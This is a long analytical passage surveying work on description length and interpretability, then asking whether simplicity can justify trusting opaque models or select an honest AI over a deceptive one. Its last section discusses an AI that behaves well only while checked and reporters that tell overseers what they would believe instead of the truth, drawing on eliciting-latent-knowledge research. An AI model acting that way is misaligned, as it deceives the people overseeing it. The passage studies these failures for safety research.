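A description length also combines pattern and noise in a single number. Suppose that in a string of 1,000 bits, every other bit is 0 and the rest are coin tosses. The shortest description takes about 500 bits for the tosses and perhaps 30 for the pattern, and only those 30 bits contain anything to understand. The sophistication of a string is the length of this structural part:

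$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p,d) = x \text{ for some } d,\ |p| + |d| \le C(x) + c\}$$

The program p encodes the pattern, and d supplies the details of this particular string. The definition also requires p to halt for every d. Otherwise p could be a short interpreter, and d could contain the whole pattern.

In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed a related curve, now called the structure function. For each limit on the complexity of a set, it gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest set within that limit that contains x. In the example, a limit of a few bits allows only something like the set of all 1,000-bit strings, so the logarithm is 1,000. A limit of about 30 bits also allows the set of strings with zeros in alternate places, and the logarithm drops to 500. Beyond that, each extra bit only halves the set, as stating one more coin toss would. The sophistication is the limit at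 which the steep drop ends.

Two strings of equal complexity can differ greatly in sophistication. A string of n coin tosses has a complexity of about n and almost no structure. Antunes and colleagues contrast it with the string that records, for every program shorter than n bits, whether the program halts. This string has $2^n - 1$ bits but a complexity of only about n. If a computer is given the number of these programs that halt, it can recover the string by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, because the rest will run forever. The description is short, but the time needed to recover the string from it grows faster than any computable function of n.

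Antunes and colleagues prove that depth and sophistication are nearly equal if each running time is replaced by the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. A very short program can count to $2^{1000}$, so any running time a real computer could reach becomes only a few bits. Under the strict definition of sophistication, almost all of a trained network would therefore count as noise, unless all its near-shortest descriptions take impossibly long to run. (Epiplexity avoids this by setting a time limit.) Sophistication is also unstable, since for some strings a small increase in c lowers it by three-quarters of the string's length. It separates structure from noise, which a total length does not, but it is of little use for measuring a network.

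### Short explanations of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how networks compute their answers, and some use description length to judge explanations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the signals inside the first. An ordinary autoencoder can compress a signal into fewer numbers. *Position* (2025) explains that a sparse one may use more numbers than the signal had, but sets all except a few to zero. The nonzero numbers are the active features, and researchers try to find a meaning for each.

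People often score these explanations by counting active features, because human ratings of clarity are slow to collect and cannot be used directly in training. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) recommends description length instead, and demonstrates the method on MNIST digits. It also requires features to add up independently, so that a person can interpret each one separately. Having few active features does much to shorten a description, but an explanation with fewer active features can still need a longer one. Naming 5 active features out of 1,000 and giving each a 4-bit strength takes 63 bits, while doing the same for 4 out of a million takes 91 bits. In the extreme, a list with one feature for every training image would need only one active feature per image but would explain nothing.

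Sparse autoencoders describe a network's signals rather than the parameters that compute them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. They took a small language model of 67 million parameters and split 24 of its tables of parameters into simple tables called subcomponents. A table of 768 by 3,072 holds about 2.4 million numbers, but each subcomponent is the product of one column and one row, so 3,840 numbers describe it. The method trains the subcomponents to have four properties:

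- Together with a small remainder, they add up to the original parameters.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, hardly changes the output.
- Each involves as little computation as possible.

A helper network predicts which subcomponents an input needs, and a search procedure looks for removals that spoil the output.

The requirement about removals excludes an explanation with a separate component for every training example, each built to reproduce the network's output on that example by itself. Each input would then need only one component, but the collection would be a lookup table of the training data, unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out because leaving in components made for other examples would change the output.

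To encourage simple subcomponents, they make the penalty on each subcomponent grow slightly faster than the number of inputs that use it. Part of their reasoning is that a subcomponent needed on more inputs has to be specified more precisely. If the damage from rounding grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total damage the same. The $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter that MDL uses for n data points grow at the same rate.

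About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. Many had recognizable roles, such as two that jointly detect "it" followed by a verb like "is". The researchers also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one subcomponent by hand, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

The descriptions are still incomplete and long by human standards. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the search procedure had 320 steps to find harmful removals, the output became much worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such removals, because even idle parts of a network add a little noise that a search can exploit. But they think much more resistance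 is achievable. Just naming 205 of the 10,000 subcomponents takes about 1,400 bits, and those 205 contain more than 300,000 numbers.

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation that leads from input to output. They concede that a short description of the parameters used is "merely a proxy measure" for this. Rule 30 shows that the two can differ greatly, since its parameters take only eight bits but its computation takes half a million steps. In the language model, 205 subcomponents form nearly 21,000 pairs, many of which could interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they call developing one an open problem.

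### When does a network have an algorithm?

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) defines an algorithm as a finite diagram whose arrows carry the names of operations. A program implements the algorithm if it results from replacing every arrow with code for the named operation. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for example, can use remainders or repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse is not true because there are other ways to compute a remainder.

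By this definition, a network's complete list of parameter tables could count as an algorithm, but Seiller considers it uninformative. He asks instead for a succinct algorithm, one whose size is at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f grows more slowly than n. If f is the square root, the algorithm for a network of a billion bits can be at most about 32,000 bits. Seiller regards having such an algorithm as a strong form of explainability.

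Requiring a network to have a succinct algorithm is stricter than requiring it to have a short description. If someone fills a network with parameters from a pseudorandom generator, the generator and its seed describe the network briefly. But the generator's steps are not the steps the network uses to turn inputs into answers, so the generator is not a succinct algorithm for the network.

Seiller also states that the proportion of programs with succinct algorithms tends to zero as programs grow, and infers that one shouldn't expect generic settings of a network's parameters to have them. This result comes from counting all possible programs, but training doesn't pick parameters at random, so it doesn't show whether trained networks have succinct algorithms. Whether a single trained network has one also depends on f, which Seiller doesn't choose.

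The length of a description also depends on which operations are permitted. A diagram with a single arrow labelled "compute what this network computes" is very short, and the network's own program implements it. Excluding such diagrams requires fixing in advance a procedure for turning algorithms into programs, as Seiller does when he connects succinct algorithms with Kolmogorov complexity. But this procedure is a decoder, and a designer could build the network into it.

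### The reader as decoder

An explanation's length should be measured for the person who reads it, but researchers often count bits for a different decoder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's conciseness by the number of bits needed to state a sparse autoencoder's features, while people read automatically generated descriptions of those features. With 16,384 equally likely features, naming one takes 14 bits, whether it means "French text" or something that takes a page to explain.

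Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of keeping background knowledge as a separate input is better suited to judging how easy a model is to understand, since "atrial fibrillation" is a short description for a cardiologist and a long one for most other people. But a person can't work through a program with many steps in their head, so a standard for human readers also needs a limit on the number of steps.

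An experiment could estimate how much an explanation helps. Suppose a reader tries to predict 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by a model and gets 85% right without help. Encoding the decisions using these guesses takes about 610 bits. If an explanation raises the reader's accuracy to 90%, the encoding takes about 469 bits, which is 141 fewer. At one bit per character, a one-page explanation of 2,000 characters takes 2,000 bits, so it would save more bits than it uses only after about 14,000 decisions.

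A large saving would show that this reader can predict the model's answers on similar inputs, but the explanation could still be wrong about what happens inside the model. Lipton suggests that people, too, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

The reader's concepts can also change. If a network relies on a regularity that has no name, the first explanation of it will be long, but afterwards a single word may be enough. If learning the concept takes 2,000 bits and each later mention saves 50 bits, 40 mentions make up for the initial explanation.

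## Can simplicity justify trusting a model that nobody can inspect?

Nobody can fully explain how a large network works, so people who rely on one need a reason for trust that doesn't depend on an explanation. The argument that a short description provides such a reason fails at several steps. It goes that a hidden exception takes extra bits to describe, so choosing short models should mean choosing models without hidden exceptions. Agreeing on a decoder would repair at most one of the failed steps.

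### The argument

Suppose a hospital has two networks that classify scans by whether they show a tumour. One, the clean model, applies the same computation to every scan. The other performs the same computation but answers "no tumour" whenever the scan comes from a machine that goes on sale next year. Nobody has scans from that machine yet, so the two models give the same answer on every training scan, and no test on existing scans can tell them apart.

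The clean model takes a billion bits to describe. The exception adds 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of program text. The case for trusting a short model then runs as follows:

1. A hidden exception makes a model's description longer.
2. People can measure description lengths well enough to notice the difference.
3. Among models that fit the data equally well, the probability of a model of L bits is proportional to $2^{-L}$.
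4. Therefore, a short model that fits the data almost certainly has no hidden exception.
5. A model without hidden exceptions is as reliable in new conditions as in familiar ones.
6. Therefore, people can trust a short model without knowing how it works.

In the example, the clean model has $2^{200}$ times the weight of the other model, or about $10^{60}$ times. The argument depends on this ratio because the Occam bound covers only scans from the same source as the training scans, and the two models behave identically on those.

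### Does an exception cost bits?

Adding an exception to a finished program makes it longer, but the decoder determines which behaviour counts as the exception. Suppose the decoder includes a standard routine for reading scans, and the routine returns a blank image for scans from any machine it doesn't recognize. A network that uses this routine will probably answer "no tumour" for the new machine with no extra bits. The clean model now needs the additional 200 bits to replace the routine with one that can read the new scans, so the decoder favours the bad model even though nobody designed it to.

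The invariance theorem also doesn't guarantee that a lead as small as 200 bits would hold under a different decoder. Publishing the decoder before training would prevent rigging, but even a decoder everyone agreed on in advance may make the wrong behaviour the default.

### Measuring 200 bits in a billion

Measured lengths are upper bounds, and their errors are far larger than the 200 bits of the exception. For example, the gzip and LZMA2 compressions of one network's parameters differed by about 3% of the original size. For a file of a billion bits, that is about 30 million bits, or 150,000 times the length of the exception.

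These errors would largely cancel out if someone had both models and their files were identical apart from the exception. But then an ordinary file comparison would reveal the exception, with no need to measure length. The hospital has only one trained network and no clean copy. If it trained a second network for comparison, almost every parameter would be different, and the two measured lengths would probably differ by much more than 200 bits for reasons unrelated to exceptions.

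### Odds against one exception and odds against any

Even with exact lengths, the odds of $2^{200}$ to one would apply only to this particular exception. Someone deciding whether to trust an opaque model wants to know whether it has any harmful exception, and very many exceptions are possible.

Suppose a description needs 10 bits to announce that an exception follows, and then states the exception e in a prefix code with length L(e). The exception for the new machine takes 190 of these further bits, which brings its cost to 200. By the Kraft inequality, the total weight of all models that add an exception to the clean model, relative to the weight of the clean model itself, is

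$$\sum_e 2^{-(10 + L(e))} \le 2^{-10}$$

If the code wastes no codewords, the total reaches this limit, and the odds against any exception are only about 1,000 to one. Each possible exception is improbable because it takes 190 bits to specify, but the number of possible exceptions is correspondingly large. If announcing an exception took only one bit, the odds against any exception would be two to one.

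Many of these exceptions would be harmless because they concern inputs that never occur. The odds against a harmful one are therefore better than 1,000 to one, but a description length doesn't show how much better.

### Does training follow the prior?

The probability $2^{-L}$ in the third step can be either a degree of belief or how often training produces a model. If it is a degree of belief, only people who accept the decoder have reason to rely on it.

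If the prior $2^{-L}$ describes how often training produces a given model with an $L$-bit description, it needs evidence from training. Mingard and colleagues found a preference of roughly this strength, but only for very small functions and not for all starting parameters. Nobody has shown that training a network of a billion bits follows the same rule to within 200 bits. If the true preference were $2^{-L/100}$, the clean model would be only four times as probable as the model with the exception, whose description is 200 bits longer.

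There is a better reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce this exception. Training adjusts parameters in response to errors on the training scans, and none of those scans comes from the new machine. Nothing would push the network to develop a detector for it. This reason comes from knowing how training works, and it doesn't require anyone to count bits. It also doesn't rule out an exception that a person inserts deliberately. (A deceptive model, which behaves well only while people are testing it, would be a different case again.)

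### A model without exceptions can still fail

The fifth step is wrong even if the model has no exceptions. The new machine might produce images that are sharper or have different contrast, and the model might miss half the tumours by applying its usual computation to them.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a medical example of a system that may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended diagnoses and treatments for cancer, had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. The system could perform worse in South Korea without anyone programming an exception for that country.

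The measurement problem rules out using the argument on a real network. Even someone who knew every length exactly could not draw the conclusion, because a model can fail without an exception. The objections about the decoder and training are less conclusive. People can agree on a decoder, and future experiments could show how strongly training favours short models, but neither would be enough to rescue the argument.

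### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Simplicity is more useful in new conditions if people first restrict what a rule may depend on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, although its theorems also show how preferring short rules can cause failures.

Two kinds of language model can learn to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A chain-of-thought model writes all its steps in one text and reads the whole text before choosing each new token. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem, such as square(4), and passes back only the answer. Both models learn from the same computations.

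The restriction matters little when the test expressions come from the same source as the training expressions. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that, for the type of network they study, a chain-of-thought model can imitate any recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The guarantee on its errors therefore worsens by at most roughly a constant factor.

A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data can go wrong in new conditions. Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training examples are all the strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of these two may be shorter than the general rule. The list makes no errors in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

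The main theorem about shortcuts assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem. Let g be the shortest rule that fits the training data while reading only the current subproblem. Suppose a learner that reads the whole text finds a shorter rule f that also fits. Then f gives a wrong answer to at least one subproblem from the training data when given that subproblem alone. Otherwise, f would fit the training data while reading only subproblems, and g would not be the shortest such rule.

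In these cases the shorter rule is demonstrably less reliable, and it fails on a subproblem that occurred in training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a learner can also pick a shortcut when the rules are equally long.

A rule that fits the training data and reads only the current subproblem will be correct on every subproblem from training, whatever larger problem contains it, because it receives the same input as before. This guarantee doesn't depend on the rule's length, and it doesn't extend to new subproblems.

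The experiments used networks with six layers and training computations of up to 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for computations of different lengths:

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

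On the longest computations, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing one of ten digits. The recursive model got worse when some subproblem texts were longer than any in training, a length its guarantee doesn't cover.

Yang, Li and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the shortcut's answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value while working out the final answer, got 87.3% right. Across six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model got between 0.3% and 14.7% of the altered data right, while the recursive model got between 86.0% and 99.7%.

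These networks learned by ordinary training, and nobody measured the lengths of the rules they found. The experiments therefore show that hiding irrelevant context prevents certain shortcuts, but not that training produced those shortcuts because they were short. The theory also depends on someone knowing which context is relevant. The decoder for the recursive model extracts the current subproblem without adding bits to the description length, so the knowledge that makes short rules work is built into the decoder.

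The hospital could use the same approach. If its software removed the machine's name from each file and converted all scans to one standard format, a network could not have an exception that depends on the name. Engineers can check this without understanding the network, because they only need to inspect the software that prepares its inputs. But the noise in an image may still reveal which machine produced it. The formal guarantee would also be useless in practice, because it covers only inputs identical to those in training, and no two patients' scans are identical.

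### Scorzato's language-independent complexity

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato also gives simplicity a role in reliability, and claims to measure simplicity without depending on a particular language. Scorzato defines a model's epistemic complexity as the length of all the assumptions needed to derive its results, in the shortest formulation that any language allows. The formulation must connect the model to measurable quantities.

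Scorzato roughly estimates that a typical scientific theory takes between 100 and 10,000 characters, including the background science it relies on. A deep network can have billions of parameters. He counts details such as these parameters because nobody knows which of them affect the predictions.

Taking the minimum over all languages makes the measure independent of language by definition. But the minimum might be trivial, because any given model can be stated in a single word in some language. Scorzato considers a network that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Someone could describe every picture by a list of numbers that includes ξ, the network's output, which runs from 0 for a cat to 1 for a dog. In this language the whole model is "cat if ξ is below 1/2, otherwise dog", with a single parameter.

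He excludes this one-parameter formulation because ξ is not measurable. In his sense, a quantity is measurable only if an imperceptible change to an object can't move its value from one confident extreme to the other. Networks fail this condition because of adversarial examples, which look the same to people as correctly classified images but which the network misclassifies, often with a confidence score above 99%.

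Scorzato acknowledges that this isn't a general proof. It rules out one easy way of making a network's description short, but another formulation might be both short and measurable. He considers finding such a formulation a major challenge that nobody has met.

One can get around the argument without using unmeasurable quantities, because the condition of measurability limits the words for things in the world but not the words for mathematical objects. Like the machine built around a record of coin tosses, a language could have a long number k built in, and the digits of k could be the network's parameters. The model would then be "apply the standard architecture with parameters k", and its inputs would still be the colours of the picture's dots, which anyone can measure. To exclude this, one would have to require a definition of k in some more basic mathematical language, and that language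 would be a reference decoder.

The argument also has the odd consequence that a robust network, one without adversarial examples, could be extremely simple by this measure however many parameters it had, because ξ could count as measurable and the one-parameter formulation would be allowed again. Measurability depends on the observer too. A computer can read the exact colour of every dot and get the same value of ξ each time, so the preferred vocabulary depends partly on human eyesight, as it does with green and grue.

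The measure doesn't supply the probability that the argument from simplicity needs. Scorzato prefers one model to another if it is better in simplicity or accuracy and no worse in the other. This favours the clean classifier over the one with the exception, but it doesn't make the clean one trustworthy. He would say both are so complex that nobody can review their assumptions or identify all the rival models needed to estimate their errors.

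He equates interpretability with low epistemic complexity and doesn't require anyone to follow the computation. By this standard, rule 30 is highly interpretable even though nobody can foresee its thousandth row. He defends the standard by arguing that physicists also need computers to work out the consequences of their equations.

### Why test results are not enough

Scorzato argues that statistics alone can't establish reliability either. Infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case, so every estimate of error depends on assumptions that the data don't settle. More data can outweigh the initial assumptions only if the model stays fixed, but in machine learning people can produce new models faster than they can collect labelled data.

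He is right that testing needs assumptions, but that doesn't show that simplicity is the right one to add. He mentions Newton's laws, which people tested for more than two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold. But Newton's laws are also among the shortest theories in physics, so they are just as much a reason not to trust a short model outside the conditions in which people tested it.

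Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, makes a related case without appealing to simplicity. He argues that past success alone, which he calls a brute inductive consideration, can't justify belief in a network's reliability. The track record of deep learning as a whole doesn't justify it, because nobody has recorded all the failed attempts. A particular network's test results are more informative, but he thinks they aren't sufficient by themselves.

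His main reason is underspecification. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Because the networks are opaque, scientists can't find and discard the bad ones. The hospital's two classifiers are an extreme case, because no number of scans from the old machines would distinguish them.

His other reason is that extreme cases are often more common in real data than people expect. This reason is weaker when the test is a fair sample of future inputs, because the guarantee from such a test holds however unusual some scans are. Extreme cases remain a problem when a few rare errors cause most of the harm. If an exception applies to one scan in a million, the hospital would need to test about three million scans for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

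Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on grounds that differ from their reasons for trusting instruments or human experts.

### Trust without interpretability

Computational reliabilists think people can be justified in believing a computer's results without following how it produced them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the view for computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. They adapt a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

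- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match observations
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to have reasons for trusting these sources. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends or measure how much each source adds to reliability.

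Verification can cover less of a neural network than of a simulation. A simulation starts from equations that people wrote down, so they can check the program against those equations. A trained network has no such equations, so people can verify the training software but not the rule that the network learned.

Robustness analysis is more promising. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic, one that tracks individual people in Italy and one that divides the population into cells on a grid. If such different models make the same prediction, the prediction is less likely to be an artefact of either. The hospital could train five networks with different random seeds and compare their answers on the first scans from the new machine. An accidental exception in one network would probably show up as a disagreement. This comparison does what the argument from simplicity was supposed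 to do, without requiring anyone to measure description length. But it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that all five networks had learned, and networks trained on the same data are likely to learn the same shortcuts.

In his later work, Durán applies the approach to machine learning and adds that accuracy isn't enough. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To rule out memorization, Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán objects that criminality is a social and legal category, so facial features alone can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is.

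Wu and Zhang's control experiment also couldn't rule out a shortcut. If the photographs of convicts and of other people were collected differently, a network could learn to tell the two groups apart by that difference. Randomly reassigning the labels would remove the difference between the groups along with any real pattern. A rule that relied on such a difference might well be very short.

Durán wants three kinds of evidence that a model is reliable: technical performance, a sound connection to the relevant science, and scrutiny by the scientific community. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record so far. His theory doesn't settle how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

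In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and that they can sometimes achieve these aims without it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and there are good moral reasons for its decisions. Doctors likewise prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

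They also argue that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair rule for allocating donated organs that disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less. The example is a good one, but it also shows why inspection is useful. A reader of the rule would notice the clause about sports cars immediately, whereas a tester would probably miss it unless some test patients drove such a car.

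Trust doesn't always require interpretability, as Krishnan and Babic et al. argue. But the comparison with medicines supports testing a model in the conditions where it will be used. A clinical trial gives a drug to people like those who will take it, and the equivalent for a scan classifier is a trial on the new machine.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

The hospital's choices differ in whether they would reveal an accidental exception for the new machine, and whether they would reveal a shortcut that depends on features of the old machines:

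| Evidence or measure | Accidental exception | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Test on scans from the old machines | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Test on scans from the new machine | Finds it | Finds it if it causes errors there |
| Track record at other hospitals | Finds it only if they use the new machine | Finds it only if their scans differ in the relevant way |
| Agreement among separately trained networks | Probably finds it, given new scans | Misses it if all the networks share it |
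| Removing the machine's identity from the input | Prevents it if nothing else identifies the machine | Prevents it if it relied on that information |
| Shorter measured description | Too imprecise to find it | May favour it |

Testing the network on scans from the new machine is the most useful single step, and it may not take many scans. Ten scans with known tumours would be enough to detect a network that always outputs "no tumour". If a network classified 300 randomly chosen scans from the new machine without an error, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on that machine is below 1%.

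The model that does better on familiar data can do worse on new data. In one of the experiments with planted shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model got 99.7% of familiar problems right and the recursive model got 90.3%. When the shortcut stopped working, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 0.3% and the recursive model's fell to 86.0%.

A track record mainly provides evidence about rare failures, because years of use cover many more cases than a trial. But it applies to a new hospital only to the extent that the machines and patients are similar, and it becomes weaker evidence if the network is retrained.

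Description length adds the least, though it may still be useful for monitoring. If a supplier's update to a network takes millions of bits to describe but doesn't change any test result, the hospital should ask what the extra bits are for.

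## Can a preference for simplicity select an honest AI over a deceptive one?

A deceptive AI might behave well whenever people are checking, and so give the same answers as an honest one to every question they know how to mark. People would then need something other than behaviour to tell the two apart, and several researchers have asked whether simplicity could work. Most of their arguments are discouraging, because an honest model's description may be no shorter than a deceptive one's.

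### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

An AI meant to serve people has to find out what they want, and the obvious evidence is what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in each situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

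In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. Her hand loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and she calls instead of folding. She may want money and judge from the odds that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites here.

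In practice we would watch Alice play other hands. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows her whole policy, π. Any reward function is still compatible with π, because the planner might ignore the reward function and output π regardless. The AI could then do great harm. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

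The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Unfortunately, some absurd pairs are very simple:

- Alice wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner outputs π whatever the reward function.
- Alice is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to the action she takes and 0 to all others.
- Alice is perfectly irrational. She hates everything she does, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

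To see why these are simple, take the shortest pair that explains the behaviour, whatever it is. A program that prints this pair needs only a short extra instruction to apply p to R, which gives π. Another short instruction builds any of the absurd pairs from π. If the two instructions take c bits together, then

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\text{shortest pair}) + c$$

The true pair therefore can't be more than c bits shorter than an absurd one. A similar instruction negates both parts of a pair, turning the true explanation into one of nearly the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

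The inequality doesn't show that simplicity is useless, because if c were 300 bits, the true pair could still be up to $2^{300}$ times as probable as an absurd one. The stronger conclusion needs another claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture: the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones because it contains information that π doesn't. In an experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to state how much of each price is bias and how much is preference. People's judgements about such matters vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. If settling such matters took 5,000 bits beyond π, and an absurd pair took 300 bits beyond π, the absurd pair would be $2^{4700}$ times as probable.

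This conjecture is plausible, but it is the weakest step. The policy π includes everything Alice would say about her wishes if someone gave her a month to think. If a short instruction could pick out the right question and the right conditions, the true pair would be about as short as the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this because people's self-assessments depend on their history and on how the question is worded. They also point out that philosophers have looked for such a procedure for a long time.

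Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the pair in which Alice wants nothing takes no longer to run than π does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't help either, since that still allows a pair in which Alice wants nothing in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the other half.

The measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference machine, or language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the true pair is the single symbol 0. Their inequality holds in every language that can state the instructions briefly, which includes all ordinary programming languages, so switching among these languages won't make the simplicity rule work. A language with built-in knowledge about human wishes might make it work. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge "normative assumptions",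 and infer that people must share some of it because they often agree about what other people want.

They also consider examining Alice's decision procedure. If it estimates Bob's hand from the cards, she is playing for money, and if it estimates his hand from his manner, she is not. But this works only for someone who already knows what the parts of the procedure represent.

### Saying what is true and saying what people would believe

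The same difficulty arises when people want an AI to tell them what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI then carries out a sequence that leads to footage people like. Footage of a safe diamond looks good, but so does footage from a camera that someone has tampered with. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must have worked out which of the two is happening.

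Engineers could therefore attach a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's internal signals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator translates the signals that represent the diamond into words. A human simulator infers from the predicted footage what a person watching it would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who provide the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

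A penalty on complexity can favour honesty, but may stop doing so as the predictor grows. The honest model, the direct translator, needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. That dictionary grows with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size because it contains one person's whole understanding of the world. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 billion bits. If the dictionary for a modest predictor takes 1 billion, the penalty favours the direct translator. If a later predictor reasons in ways so foreign that the dictionary takes 100 billion, the penalty favours the human simulator by 90 billion bits.

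Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth with a predictor that represents the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, each further from "how many people are in the room". They admit that the example isn't realistic. They look for the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty isn't reliable in general, but not how often it would fail.

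The sample code in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* penalizes the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which is ordinary weight decay and not a number of bits. The result depends on the reporter's architecture, and even more on the predictor, which the reporter can read without penalty. The predictor is effectively part of the decoder. If one of its signals happened to mean "the diamond is in the room", the honest answer would take almost no description, but if the same knowledge were scattered over millions of signals, the honest answer might take a very long one. The ranking of the two reporters can therefore change with the predictor's internal format, even if its predictions stay the same.

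In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how long a dictionary for translating a model's internal signals into honest answers has to be. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of a network's internal signals, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was false, especially from the middle layers. A probe on 4,000 signals, with 16 bits per weight, takes 64,000 bits, so the dictionary for these models was very short. But the models had learned to err on questions whose answers people could check, whereas the worst case concerns knowledge for which people have no ready concepts.

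### Rewarding speed or compression instead

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the situation, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. This advantage disappears if the predictor is so large that looking anything up is slow, or if the training questions are easy for the human simulator. Training questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator could restore it, if they can be found.

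"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that wait until the predictor has computed the footage, since a reporter that needs the footage is probably imitating a viewer. The counterexample is a competent thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, viewers will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter that imitates a viewer can therefore avoid the penalty by answering that the diamond is safe before the predictor computes the footage.

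A cleverer way to compress the reporter is to define a diamond as whatever is rare, hard and sparkling and comes from the earth's mantle, and then search for signals that fit, instead of spelling out how the predictor represents diamonds. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, whereas the human simulator has to contain everything people believe about them. But the search needs a rule that excludes the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether one exists.

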